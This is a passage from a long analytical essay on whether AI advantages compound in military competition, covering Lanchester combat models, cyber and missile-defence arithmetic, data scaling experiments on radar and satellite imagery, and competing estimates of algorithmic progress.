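Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings as an example. The Allies relied on deception to make German forces cover many possible landing sites, and they already struggled with congestion on Sword Beach. If both armies had been far larger, Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily, while the Allies would have had little room for their extra troops.

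The second model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about but the people who could fix them do not. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds x of them at random, the attacker has x(1 − x/100) that the defender has missed. The attacker has nine usable flaws when both sides find 10, 25 when both find 50, and nine again when both find 90. If the defender finds all 100, the attacker has none, however good its tools are.

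This reversal requires defenders to fix the flaws they find. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) points out that each fix means changing a working system without breaking anything that depends on it. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they discover, the attacker's total becomes x(1 − x/200), which keeps rising until it reaches 50. The advantage never shifts back towards defence, even though both sides' tools have improved at the same rate.

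Bono's own model adds a second difficulty for defenders, because attackers also use AI to get around their defences. The more a defender has invested, the more protection an attacker can remove this way. Suppose an attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time before either side invests in AI, and the defender's investment cuts this to about 5 per cent. An attacker that doubles the force of its attacks raises the figure to 9 per cent. If its AI also halves the benefit of the defender's investment, the figure rises to 14 per cent.

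Even so, Bono proves that investment in this contest settles at a single equilibrium from any starting point if the returns to the attacker's investment diminish and defences don't erode too quickly. If defences erode exponentially, the model can have several equilibria, and an early lead might determine which one the two sides reach. Outcomes in the model also depend heavily on whether a defender can use signs of an attack on one system to recognise attacks on others. Without such sharing, the defender's effort can be spread so thinly over a growing number of systems that it has little effect.

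Missile defence may never reach the stage at which growth in both arsenals favours the defender. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the operations researchers Washburn and Kress, a ship fires the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success and the ship fires two per missile, 9 per cent of the missiles get through. If all of those hit the ship, ten missiles produce about one hit and 100 produce nine, even though the ship has ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

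Software that improved the interceptors' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would cut the nine hits to four. A modest technical gain has a larger effect in this model than in Lanchester's because each incoming missile has to survive two attempts to stop it.

Drone swarms could favour either the attacker or the defender. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn, so unlike missiles, they might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that large enough swarms would eventually favour the defender. They expect such effects to become more important because AI and robotics make it cheap to multiply software and machines. Two rivals that advance at the same pace could then move from a period that favours attack to one that favours defence, or get stuck in the first.

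### Whether algorithms replace weapons

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study, Burdette and colleagues (2026) recommend that the American military look for ways to use AI in support of "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mass here means large numbers of weapons, and mission command means that senior officers set the aims while local units decide how to achieve them. Their view is close to the opposite of the idea that algorithms will displace weapons, which assumes that a force with better software will need fewer of them.

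The RAND team's case for mass relies on the square law. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their historical example, the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, a threefold advantage in numbers would have cancelled that out. The team thinks nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

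In the scenario that ScienceBlog describes, 300 autonomous jets with the same nine-to-one advantage face 950 simpler drones, and the drones win. Under the square law, about 304 drones survive. But the break-even point is 900 drones, and against 890 the jets would win with about 45 aircraft left. This model does have a threshold, but it depends on fleet size as much as on software quality.

AI strengthens the case for larger fleets by making aircraft cheaper. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, which needs no cockpit, life support or pilot training. Under the square law, a J-20 would then have to be 22 times as effective as the robot to break even for equal spending.

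That conclusion depends on the square law, which historical battles support poorly. The J-20 would need to be only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law, and about three times under Hartley's fit, so a nine-to-one advantage would be enough for it to win in both cases. The 300 jets would also beat the 950 drones under the linear law. The cheap drones' victory is therefore not established, though the point about cost would favour larger fleets under any of the three laws.

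Software can also increase the number of units when the units are software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) expects AI to expand what cyber operations can achieve mainly by relieving the shortage of human experts. The chain model suggests why this could matter more than better technique. One team with 95 per cent reliability at each step completes a 20-step operation 36 per cent of the time. If twenty teams with 90 per cent reliability at each step make independent attempts, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. That chance would be lower if the defender learned from the first attempt.

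The RAND team expects AI to help forces hide and deceive as well as search. An AI system could coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The team argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly. Many NP-hard problems are easy in most practical cases, however, so this argument is weaker than it sounds. The team argues more convincingly that an AI system cannot analyse information that no sensor collected, however intelligent it is.

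Because of the same limit, the team expects mission command to survive. Units at the front and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, however good their software is. In cyber conflict, the team thinks AI could help defenders by preventing flaws in software before anyone installs it, although AI security tools would also become targets. It concludes that the advantage may go to whichever side reorganises its forces best, even if a rival has the better algorithm.

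### From better AI to a victory

Andrew Lohn (2026), in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, applies similar doubts to the AI race as a whole. He argues that developing and deploying better AI is only the first step. The AI must then provide a specific competitive advantage, and a government needs a theory of victory, an account of how that advantage leads to success despite the adversary's efforts to prevent it. Any of these steps can fail.

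Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. Better AI may be decisive, help substantially, make little difference or even be counterproductive, depending on the application. He expects it to be decisive in some cases, but thinks the adversary's countermeasures and bottlenecks outside AI will limit their number. A lead in AI may also be "too small and fleeting" to provide many decisive advantages.

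Lanchester's equations partly support him on the first point. A small edge always wins in the equations, but much less reliably once chance plays a part. Whether a brief edge matters depends on when a side uses it. Suppose two forces have 100 units each, and each unit destroys one enemy unit every 100 days. Red's software makes it 20 per cent more effective for the first ten days, until green copies it. Red then has about 91 units against 89. If the fight continues under the square law, red ends with 19 survivors, nearly half of the 41 it would have had by keeping its edge throughout. The brief edge has a lasting effect because green can't recover the units it lost before copying the software. With the random accidents described earlier, red's chance of winning from day ten is only about 59 per cent.

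Even a decisive advantage in one kind of fighting may not win a war. Lohn sets out six theories of victory. The United States has mainly pursued dominance, in which a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one. It has also tried denial, for instance through export controls that keep technology from its adversaries. A third theory is cooperation, in which states share the supply chain and the rewards of AI. A country that cooperated could benefit from better AI without defeating a rival.

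## Experiments on what more data buys

A small technical edge can decide a battle between equal forces, and the popular argument is that a state gets this edge from data. Researchers have measured how much models improve with more training data, mostly using text and photographs but also radar and satellite images. Each extra batch of data usually helps less than the one before, and in some experiments extra data made the model worse.

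### How a scaling experiment works

Researchers train the same design of model several times, each time from scratch on a larger sample of data. They test every version on examples that none of them has seen, plot the errors against the amount of data, and fit a curve, which they call a scaling law. The usual curve is

error = E + B · D^(−b)

where D is the amount of training data and B is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent b determines how fast the error falls. E is a floor that no amount of data can remove. Text has such a floor, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain, because the start of a sentence rarely settles what the next word will be.

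Suppose that b = 0.3 and there is no floor. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a 19 per cent cut. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data (2^(1/0.3)), and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. A system that misidentifies 1 per cent of vehicles would need over 2,000 times as much data to misidentify only 0.1 per cent. A floor makes this harder, because more data shrinks only the part of the error above the floor.

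Hestness and colleagues published early curves of this kind in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues established them for large language models in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues refined them in 2022 into a law that covers both the amount of data and model size. The curves can predict error well beyond the points used to fit them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 1,000 language models, fitted curves to runs with up to 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and predicted the error at 200 billion to within about 0.4 per cent.

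The exponent is less dependable. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that it isn't a universal property of the data, since it can change with how researchers process the data or set up the network. Researchers therefore can't assume that an exponent measured on web text also holds for drone video.

A power law also limits how much a lead in data is worth. With b = 0.3, a state with twice its rival's data makes 19 per cent fewer errors, whether they have 200 and 100 images or 2 million and 1 million. But it has to gather data twice as fast as its rival to keep that advantage. If the states with 200 and 100 images each add 1,000 more, the leader's advantage falls to less than 3 per cent.

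### Stretching scarce data

Developers who run out of fresh data can train on the same data again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much this helps language models. A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes, or after about ten when the model was small relative to the amount of training.

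Beyond some point, repeating data makes the model worse because it memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns. Lovelace and colleagues found that each extra pass harms the model more than the last. Chai and Xiong predict that the best model from a pool of 500 million tokens is trained for about five passes, and that using more compute on the same pool then makes the result worse.

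But that limit depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising. They also averaged the predictions of several models. Their best set of five models did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times the data. The more often quoted figure of 5.17 times is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

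The improved methods lowered error at every amount of data, but their fitted exponents were about the same as the standard method's, at 0.23 to 0.24. At these exponents, halving the part of the error above the floor takes 18 to 20 times the data. A follower with the improved method and slightly more than a quarter of the leader's data could match a leader that still used the standard method, at least at this small scale. If both adopted the improved method, the leader would regain its advantage.

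Developers can also generate synthetic data. In a sequel, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times. Training on the rewrites along with the originals worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real data, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rewrites. Inserting generated explanations into each document raised the figure to 1.80. But the model that generated the new text, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain all of the gain, though they did not test the method with a generator trained only on the scarce data.

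Kang and colleagues found that, with a large data budget, training on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text could reach the same error five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks was worse.

Synthetic data are most useful when the generator represents the world accurately. Military developers can simulate radar images from 3D models of enemy vehicles, but they can't model the appearance of a tank they have never seen. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) also cautions that vehicles in actual operations may differ significantly from the 3D models.

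*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives a theoretical result that mildly favours the side with more data. In a simple statistical model, the number of useful passes over a dataset grows with the logarithm of its size. Under that rule, a state with ten million examples could get about a sixth more value from each example than a state with one million. This advantage grows faster for data in which a few patterns are common and most are rare.

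### Recognising vehicles, ships and aircraft

The best public learning curves for a military task come from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground through cloud and in darkness. The standard test is MSTAR, a set of images of ten vehicles, including tanks and armoured personnel carriers, that American military research agencies released in the 1990s. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) gives the accuracy of one method on MSTAR and three other datasets as the number of training images per class grows. The last column shows the exponent b calculated from the fall in error between 10 and 100 images per class, assuming error has no floor.

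| Dataset | 10 images | 20 images | 40 images | 100 images | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR (vehicles) | 92.3% | 96.4% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 1.5 |
| OpenSARShip (ships) | 69.1% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 80.3% | 0.2 |
| FUSAR-Ship (ships) | 61.0% | 66.5% | 72.1% | 78.2% | 0.25 |
| SAR-AIRcraft (aircraft) | 63.5% | 70.3% | 74.8% | 83.3% | 0.34 |

On MSTAR, five images of each vehicle gave about 80 per cent accuracy. Going from 10 to 20 images added four percentage points, and the next 80 added only about three. The ship and aircraft curves are closer to the example with b = 0.3.

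Returns from more data are also uneven. Accuracy on OpenSARShip rose by less than two points between 10 and 40 images and by almost ten between 40 and 100, so returns increased over part of the curve. With 200 images per class, average accuracy reached 85 per cent, but the system recognised no general cargo ships. This unevenness may be partly noise, because results for individual classes fluctuate as the training set grows.

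The MSTAR curve is probably steep in large part because the test is easy. The training and test images show the same vehicles in the same surroundings, from angles only two degrees apart. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle at the centre of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of background. A network trained on the background alone still identified 73 per cent of the missing vehicles, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

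Shaya then used a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. A network trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil was 96.8 per cent accurate on new images from those scenes, but 22.8 per cent accurate on images from cities, factories and woodland. The latter figure rose to 30.8 per cent when Shaya trained and tested a network on the vehicles alone, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

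Changing the radar's viewing angle similarly reduced accuracy. With 230 training images per vehicle, accuracy was 83 to 89 per cent at angles the network had trained on, but 57 per cent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. Developers with much more data at every angle might do better, but Shaya didn't test this.

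The network's mistakes also looked like confident identifications. In one experiment, its training images showed 30 of the vehicles at the test angle and the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It misidentified 89.5 per cent of the test images of those ten as one of the other 30. An enemy could exploit this weakness by introducing a new vehicle or finding a new way to disguise an old one.

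Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 of them, was 16.8 per cent accurate in the new scenes, while a network pretrained on ordinary photographs was 22.8 per cent accurate. Which of the two does better depends on how researchers train them, but both did badly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, likewise found no method that coped with every change in conditions.

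Adding more satellite images can improve a model very little. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained models at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the American government, on samples from a collection of over a million satellite images. They estimated an exponent of only 0.03 for the fall in error as data increases. Taken literally, this means that doubling the data would cut the error by 2 per cent, and halving the error would take about ten billion times as many images.

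That estimate is fragile because it comes from only three of six training runs. The other three stopped improving early, and a curve through all six fits poorly. Wickrema and colleagues also fitted the curve without subtracting a floor, which makes the estimated exponent too small if a floor exists. Their result is better evidence for diminishing returns than for any particular exponent.

Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, found a case in which more data gave worse results. They trained models on a pool of 51 million satellite image tiles, many showing similar scenes, or on random samples of it. Each model was trained on 200 million images in total, counting repeats. Training on a 1.5 per cent sample, with each image repeated about 267 times, led to 92.2 per cent accuracy on later recognition tasks, against 89.1 per cent for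 the full pool. The advantage shrank to 0.76 points under a second scoring method.

By contrast, discarding half of the images in ImageNet, a curated set of photographs of many kinds of object, lowered accuracy by more than four points once training was long enough. Variety seems to matter more than volume, so a state with the largest archive of satellite pictures may have much less of an advantage than the number of pictures suggests.

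### The loop between deployment and data

The argument for compounding is that using AI produces data that can improve it. For example, a drone records video that engineers use to train a better version. Commanders then order more of these drones, which record more video. This is the military counterpart of Weber's map application. Taddeo, Kot and Nebe argue that defence institutions can and should use battlefield data to develop AI, and Ukraine has built data platforms partly for this purpose. But no published experiment appears to have measured whether such a loop makes a military system improve at an accelerating rate.

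Simple arithmetic suggests it would usually slow down. Suppose b = 0.3, and halving a system's error doubles the rate at which it gathers data because commanders use it twice as much. Each halving takes ten times as much new data as the last, but the data arrive only twice as fast, so each halving takes five times as long. If the first takes a month, the second takes five months and the third about two years. The pace would stay steady only if each halving raised the rate of data gathering tenfold.

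The loop could accelerate on a curve as steep as MSTAR's, where halving the error takes only about 1.6 times the data. But it would not accelerate for long, because a system that is already 99.8 per cent accurate has few errors left to remove.

A head start also matters less as time passes. Suppose two states run the same loop with b = 0.3, each starting with almost no data, and one begins a year earlier. The state that began earlier makes 26 per cent fewer errors than the other when the other has run the loop for one year, but only about 4 per cent fewer when the other has run it for nine years.

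Weber's version is stronger because users leave the weaker product, which cuts off its supply of data. But soldiers can't switch to the enemy's drones, so a lagging army keeps generating data unless it runs short of drones or loses them before they can send back their video.

Data also lose value as the enemy adapts. Nobody seems to have measured how fast this happens. Suppose a state collects 100 hours of useful video a month, and a tenth of its stock becomes useless each month as the enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage and decoys. The useful stock then stops growing at 1,000 hours. A rival that starts from nothing and collects at the same rate will have 72 per cent of that after a year and, with b = 0.3, will make only about 10 per cent more errors than a state that has been collecting for decades. A state that permanently collects twice as fast keeps its 19 per cent advantage, but the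 advantage stops growing.

An enemy can also respond to a better model without gathering comparable data. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes how Ukraine used AI tracking in 2024 to guide drones despite Russian jamming. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage by controlling its own drones through fibre-optic cables, which jamming can't affect.

Preparing data takes time and money, which weakens the loop further. Users of a commercial app create data for free as they go about their day. Stumborg (2019), in *See You in a Month*, contrasts this with American bomb disposal teams, who sometimes had to write up what they had found after a twelve-hour patrol in extreme heat. He estimates that analysts spend as much as 80 per cent of their time finding, accessing and cleaning data. If each label costs the same and b = 0.3, a programme that has spent $1 million on labels needs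 to spend about $10 million in total to halve its error, and about $100 million to halve it again.

Automation can reduce this cost. Wickrema and colleagues labelled satellite images automatically by matching them to OpenStreetMap, a public map maintained by volunteers. The labels were less reliable in rural areas, where the map is sparse, and in places that had changed since the map was last updated. A war zone is likely to have both problems.

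Organisations can also fail to use the data they already have. The Defense Innovation Board's *Building a DoD Data Economy*, which drew on conversations with almost 100 data leaders in the American military, found that access was the central obstacle. Their most common complaint was that the data they needed were scarce, out of date or inaccessible in another part of the organisation. If a fleet records video but the engineers never receive it, the loop does not start.

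### Whether data are the new oil

Andrew Yang's claim that China's data would help it win the arms race echoes a well-known slogan from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote that if data are the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". Ryseff (2020), in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, reports that Chinese experts saw a lasting advantage in their country's large population and lax privacy controls. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, preferred, according to War on the Rocks, to compare data to "mineral ore", which is worth little until someone refines it.

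CSET's *Messier than Oil* mostly concludes that China's larger data holdings don't help its military. It argues that comparing countries' total data is an oversimplification, because the value of data depends on the application. The advantage goes to the country that first has data for a particular application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. China's commercial data are unlikely to give it an operational edge, because military systems need data from the environments where they will fight. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing useful about a shell-pocked landscape from civilian traffic data.

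Shaya's results support CSET on this point. If a network trained on sandstone fails in a city, even a billion shopping records are unlikely to help it detect tanks.

Later evidence gives less support to CSET's further claim that commercial models transfer poorly to military uses. A network first trained on ordinary photographs matched the radar-trained SARATR-X on Shaya's standard tests, and in December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform for its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini. But such models learn largely from photographs and web text that developers in many countries can obtain, so their usefulness doesn't give China's private data much military value.

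Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, similarly argue that the lack of good data in warfare is "a fundamental limitation". AI systems became good at writing code, by contrast, partly because there is a lot of code online and it is easy to check whether it works. Goldman and Grossman recommend smaller, specialised models that use better data, and consider an adequate model in service more valuable than a better one still in the laboratory.

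When data is scarce, a small amount of the right data can be very valuable. On MSTAR, going from 5 to 20 images per vehicle raised accuracy from about 80 to 96 per cent. A state that has recently fought a war may therefore have a large advantage over one that hasn't, such as China. But because the first data improves accuracy the most, China could close much of that gap with a modest amount from a partner, a spy or a short conflict of its own.

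### Which meaning of "non-linear" fits data

The experiments support curved returns more clearly than the other three meanings of "non-linear". Contrary to the popular argument, the returns usually diminish. There are exceptions, such as the middle of the OpenSARShip curve, but returns did not keep increasing with more data in any of the experiments. Diminishing returns help a follower that can gather the same kind of data as the leader.

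Thresholds can still appear in people's decisions about a system. On MSTAR, accuracy was 98.8 per cent with 60 images per vehicle and 99.0 per cent with 70. A commander who insisted on 99 per cent would field the second system and reject the first, although they are almost equally accurate.

Deploying systems could plausibly produce more training data, but with exponents like those measured for ships, aircraft and text, this feedback would have to be extraordinarily strong to make progress accelerate. Unequal access to data could still make rivals diverge if one side kept gathering relevant examples much faster, or had access to a battlefield that the other couldn't observe.

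## Measurements of algorithmic progress

Better training methods can replace compute as well as data, and researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, defines better software as software that needs less compute to reach the same capability. If last year's method needed 100 units of compute and this year's needs 25, switching to the new method is equivalent to having four times as much compute. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the largest training runs use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

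A method may improve a small training run as much as quadrupling its compute would, but the equivalent compute multiplier may be higher or lower in a large run. If the multiplier is the same at every size, all rivals gain equally from adopting the method, but if it grows with size, the rival with the most compute gains most.

### Removing innovations and retraining

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, an almost threefold gain each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which innovations produced this gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. After each change, they retrained the model and measured how much more compute it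 needed to reach the same error.

Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, although multiplying their separate effects gives a predicted gain of 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements outside the experiments raised the total to about 76 times. The 2024 estimate was 290 times that total.

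Much of the gap seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at increasing sizes, and the LSTM's error fell more slowly as compute grew. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy error target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. By contrast, the changes to Transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

The team then extrapolated to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the better division of compute between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022 contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed about 2.6. These first two innovations, whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become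 shares that add up.

This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as Transformers, so the true difference may be smaller. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in scaling exponents by 25 per cent.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The 63 per cent figure therefore doesn't predict how fast a rival that already uses Transformers would fall behind.

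In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han examined how much of the progress came from better datasets. They trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data were worth 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes were worth 3.7 times. Much of what other researchers count as algorithmic progress may therefore be better data selection. Patel and Han caution that large models may gain less from careful filtering, and that work on recipes was probably valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible.

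### Regressions across released models

Experiments like these leave out the methods that companies keep secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for them in the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and fitted the equation

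ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score and C its training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's consistent advantage, and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to a single model. Under this equation, ten times the compute raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

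Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, progress shared across developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while the Chinese company DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. After adjustment for developer and date, there was still a 41-fold difference between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. This suggests that companies can't reliably reproduce their own best results, which would make a lead in methods less secure.

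The multiples also make differences in performance sound bigger than they are. At equal compute, a 61-fold advantage in efficiency is the difference between scores of 50 per cent and about 80 per cent. The multiple is so large because scores rise slowly with compute, so closing the gap with compute alone takes a lot more of it.

Compute mattered far more than secret methods at the frontier. The best-scoring model in the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best-scoring model in the first, and scale explained 88 per cent of its performance, up from 77 per cent. Microsoft, the most efficient developer in the sample, did not have the best model in either period. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a firm or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

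### The compute needed for a fixed capability

A third method is to pick a level of capability and track the compute developers needed to reach it over successive years. Among major developers in the MMLU-Pro data, the compute needed for a low score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, they found a fall of almost 8,000-fold.

A single test is useful for comparing models for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test, such that a model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about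 sixfold a year.

At that rate, a developer whose methods are six months out of date needs about 2.4 times its rival's compute to match it. The 61-fold difference in compute between Microsoft and small developers equals about 2.3 years of algorithmic progress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 16- to 60-fold a year. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, which made later models look efficient by comparison. The figure may still describe how quickly others can reproduce the results of a leader that used compute inefficiently,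 but it is a poor estimate of how fast the best methods improve.

The table below converts each estimate into a yearly rate. For Patel and Han and for Mertens and colleagues, the rate is the total gain spread evenly over the period.

| Study | What it measures | Gain per year | Compute that a six-month lead in methods is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 1.4× |
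| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated gain over LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.4× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9× |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given capability | 6× | 2.4× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 4–7.7× |

The lower estimates cover only some kinds of progress. Patel and Han, and Gundlach and colleagues, studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. The figure from Mertens and colleagues excludes anything that only one company does well. Even on the highest estimate, a six-month lead is worth less than eight times the compute, which a well-funded rival might be able to buy.

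### Why Anthropic credits algorithms

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, which is nearly the opposite of what Mertens and colleagues conclude. A Chinese account of his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. By comparison, Our World in Data lists an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

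The studies conflict partly because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues use data that end in 2023, while Mertens and colleagues use data up to March 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that capability growth accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change alone had the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

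The choice of test affects which model counts as the frontier, even within the same period. The best model in the final period of the MMLU-Pro data was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which relied on large-scale pretraining. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, while the earlier reasoning model o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4o, which predicted text about as well as o1 did before o1's reinforcement learning, scored 127. By this measure, o1 owed its lead to reinforcement learning, then a new training method.

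The MMLU-Pro sample probably also exaggerates the growth of compute. Its best model in the first period is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Starting from a smaller model makes the later increase look larger. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow about 11-fold between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, far less than 5,000-fold.

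Compute figures for leading models are often guesses. About half of the notable models in Our World in Data's chart, including many of the newest, have no figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If outsiders overestimate an efficient developer's compute, a regression attributes gains from better methods to scale.

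The definition of compute matters too. Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used to train the final model, and the figure of 10²⁶ also covers only that. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's progress can therefore come mainly from algorithms that it was able to develop because of its chips.

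It is also unclear how much of a gain to credit to a method that works better at larger scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the new model, so the new methods seem to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. At the 2025 scale, however, they might cut it by a factor of only 2.5. Davidson expects this overestimate to be small for models a year or so apart. It can be very large in comparisons that span a decade, such as the one behind the 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs.

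Kaplan's account is better evidence about the recent frontier than the regression, because he knows how much compute Anthropic used. His account is also hard to reconcile with the idea that progress still depends mostly on ever larger training runs, since capability rose quickly in 2026 while most Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOPs. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because he doesn't know how much compute they used.

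### Whether better methods stay private

Many useful methods are public. Patel and Han tested only publicly available recipes and datasets, which together were worth about as much as a 44-fold increase in compute over six years. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to making small models more efficient. Some of what they count as company-specific also comes from elsewhere, for example when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

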